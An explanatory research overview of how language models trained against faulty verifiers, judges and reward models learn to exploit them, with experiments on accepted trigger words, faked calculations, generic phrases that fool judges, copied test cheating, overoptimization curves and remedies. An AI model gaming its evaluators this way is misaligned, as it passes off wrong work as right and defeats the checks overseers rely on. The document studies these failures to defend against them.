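Before training, the models' accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2%, so the worst fault made them less accurate. Both models adopted a style of answer that went with the accepted word, pretending to carry out a calculation and making up the result. With the polite word, they mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word to their answers. But once nearly every answer earned the reward, the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stopped improving early.

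Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 models to find out which triggers a model learns. For each model, the verifier always accepted answers containing a different short phrase. They measured how often each phrase appeared in the original model's answers, and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to answers containing the phrase. The conditional advantage is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest.

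Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because training spread a habit that produced wrong answers. Phrases with a positive advantage tended to spread even if they were rare at first, and accuracy leveled off too early. Rare phrases with a negative advantage died out and did no harm. Frequency could greatly affect accuracy even when conditional advantages were similar. Two phrases had conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14, but one appeared in 12.8% of the original answers and the other in 5.9%. Accuracy ended at 2% with the more common phrase and 89% with the rarer one. Even the rare phrases in this experiment appeared in about 5% of answers, so the results may not apply to triggers that a model finds only after a very long search.

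*J* is a poor guide to these outcomes. If the more common phrase was about as frequent in wrong answers as in others, the verifier that accepted it had a *J* of about 0.87 at the start of training. A verifier that accepts half of wrong answers at random has a *J* of only 0.5, yet training with it lowered the two models' scores by just three to six points. Egashira and colleagues also compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

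A trigger also has to work reliably. When the word linked to the bad method earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally, because a right answer earned the reward every time.

Models can learn to avoid false rejects too, and this is usually less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject from it.

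These faults were artificial, but models also learn to exploit faults in ordinary judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve generic opening phrases. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of one such phrase and no answer. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

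### When training leaves the errors alone

Zhang's experiment shows that a verifier can have many systematic errors without causing such a collapse. It compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained on the same 250 MBPP programming tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang preregistered the questions and analysis for the main comparisons before collecting the data, and scored both versions on new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

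The version that trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward in training. On new tasks, it scored 0.2 points lower than the other version, with a 90% interval from 0.7 points lower to 0.4 higher. Someone who saw only the training rewards would have thought it was clearly better. Both versions improved slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks, so the faulty tests inflated the training reward but did little damage to learning.

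False accepts stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs throughout. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and training with the original tests did not remove them. A likely reason they didn't spread is that each gap in the tests let through wrong programs for one task, and no trick worked on all tasks the way Egashira and colleagues' triggers worked on every question. In the task with the most persistent false accepts, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

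Because the errors stayed on the same tasks, a check that took little compute could predict where they would occur. Before training, Zhang had the original model write 16 programs for each task and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. On tasks where this check found such false accepts, false accepts later made up 45.9% of rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

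The results hold for two other small models, but they may not hold for larger ones or much longer training. Zhang found that false accepts did not increase when training was doubled to 800 steps. On new tasks whose original tests had similar gaps, the version trained on those tests finished 1.6 points behind. This hints at damage, but a few tasks accounted for most of the difference, and the other models did not clearly reproduce it.

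### Reward model overoptimization

Many developers train against reward models, which give graded scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as this training continues. Asking people to judge the model at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

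The proxy's score and the gold score rise together at first. Eventually the gold score falls while the proxy's score continues to rise. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its original version. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score follows

*d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks when *d* is *e*^(α/β − 1). It is back where it started when *d* is *e* (about 2.7) times as large as at the peak, and further training makes the model worse than it was originally. Overoptimization also occurs when the developer simply picks the answer with the highest proxy score. As a function of KL divergence, this reaches both the benefits and the harm sooner than reinforcement learning does.

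The experiment measures how far a proxy diverges from the gold model, but it doesn't check the gold model against human judgment. If both reward models overvalue long answers, training can make the language model's answers too long without lowering the gold score. The answers may therefore start getting worse for people before the gold score falls.

Later work has refined the curve without removing this limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new law that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments, which use a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4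 billion. These results make it easier to predict when a proxy's scores will diverge from a stronger model's.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the gold judge failed. Models trained against simpler judges learned to exploit them, which the gold judge exposed, but models trained against judges that reason before deciding wrote answers that fooled the gold judge too. One of these models won 89.6% of its comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard's second version. The reasoning judge and the gold judge shared an error that the model had learned to exploit, so the reasoning judge would look sound by the usual test, which is whether a proxy agrees with the gold standard under optimization.

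Studies that used other standards found more varied results. In Zhang's executable tests, a large gain in reward had no effect on new tasks. Egashira and colleagues, who used exact arithmetic, found outcomes ranging from a short delay to collapse. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, then compared the results on 200 requests. When GPT-4o judged the comparisons, the wins of the model trained with the most accurate reward model exceeded its losses by only four percentage points against the model trained at 75%, but by 25 points against the one trained at 65%. Three graduate students reached similar conclusions, but they judged only the finished models, so their ratings can't show whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

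### Why old accuracy figures stop applying

Training changes a verifier's error rates even if nobody changes the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted near misses, its false accept rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. An audit before training would have found a much lower rate, which would have been correct for the outputs examined.

Training against a verifier also breaks the usual correction for its known errors. Suppose a verifier has false accept and false reject rates of 5% each, so that *J* is 0.9. Training then raises the false accept rate to 95%. The verifier now passes 95% of outputs, whether they are right or wrong. Correcting this score with the old rates gives (95% − 5%)/0.9, or 100%, even if every output is wrong. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about safety margins that robot developers set from a sample of earlier behavior. The promised reliability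 applies only while new behavior resembles that sample, and it no longer does after training against the verifier.

The problem is especially clear when a model supplies its own reference. One method uses the model's most common answer to each question as the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which only 37% of these keys were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that few matched a wrong key, so most were correctly rejected. As training makes a model more consistent, more of its wrong answers will match the wrong key and be rewarded. In another experiment with this method, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

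An evaluator's accuracy before training is still worth knowing, but only as a rough guide to how training will go. According to Gupta and Joshi, in one comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But one answer checker that was far more accurate than a common alternative on fixed answers improved training results by only 0.8 points. A reward model that had resisted deliberate attacks beforehand still failed when a model trained against it.

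Errors of this kind can also pass from one model to another trained on its output. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the tests, an error rate that would seem acceptable in most datasets. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the first stage, two also learned to cheat, but their true performance only leveled off.

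### Remedies and their measured effects

Developers can fix many errors before training starts. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's study would remove about half of the false accepts. When the errors are false rejects, a small model can review the answers that a simple checker rejects. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. Nobody reported how many wrong answers the small model let through.

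Another approach is to correct the rewards for known error rates, much as Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects a score. When a checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, one such correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points over training on uncorrected rewards. It failed when the wrong answer keys came from the model's own typical mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against an error that a model can learn to trigger. The corrections would probably do poorly in such a test, since the error rates change as the model learns.

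Developers can also retrain the judge on the mistakes that a model has found. In one study, this cut the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search then found other inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers should expect to retrain a judge more than once.

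A KL penalty limits how much a model can exploit errors. In Rad and colleagues' theory, it prevents total collapse when *J* is negative, but the model still ends up worse than it started. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, at a given distance from the original model, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so stopping training earlier might have worked as well.

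Fresh ground truth works better, but the amount required depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one on every tenth step fixed most of the damage from faults that had made accuracy level off. When the trigger was a word linked to a bad method, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing collapse took a correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the word and learned to combine it with right answers. By the end, the faulty verifier accepted almost everything, so its verdicts no longer showed whether the model was right.

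Ground truth can help more when researchers choose carefully where to use it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that supply their own answer keys, in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted the labels but not when they chose the problems at random. In another study, the model's most common answer counted as the key only if the proof checker Lean could verify a proof of it. Average scores on nine benchmarks nearly matched those from training with true answers (35.4 versus 35.6 for one model). Lean is a different kind of evaluator from the model, so the two are unlikely to share many errors.

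Finally, developers can keep a panel of verifiers out of training and use it only to check the result. Wan and colleagues propose dividing the gain in the panel's score by the gain in the training verifier's score. If training raises the verifier's score by 30 points and the panel's by 15, the panel confirms half of the improvement. The ratio is unstable when the verifier's gain is small, so they recommend reporting both gains as well. They have not yet measured the ratio on robots. A panel of judge models may share the training verifier's errors, as the gold judge did in the creative writing experiment. A panel also loses some independence each time developers use it to decide which version of a model to keep, because they then select for its mistakes too.
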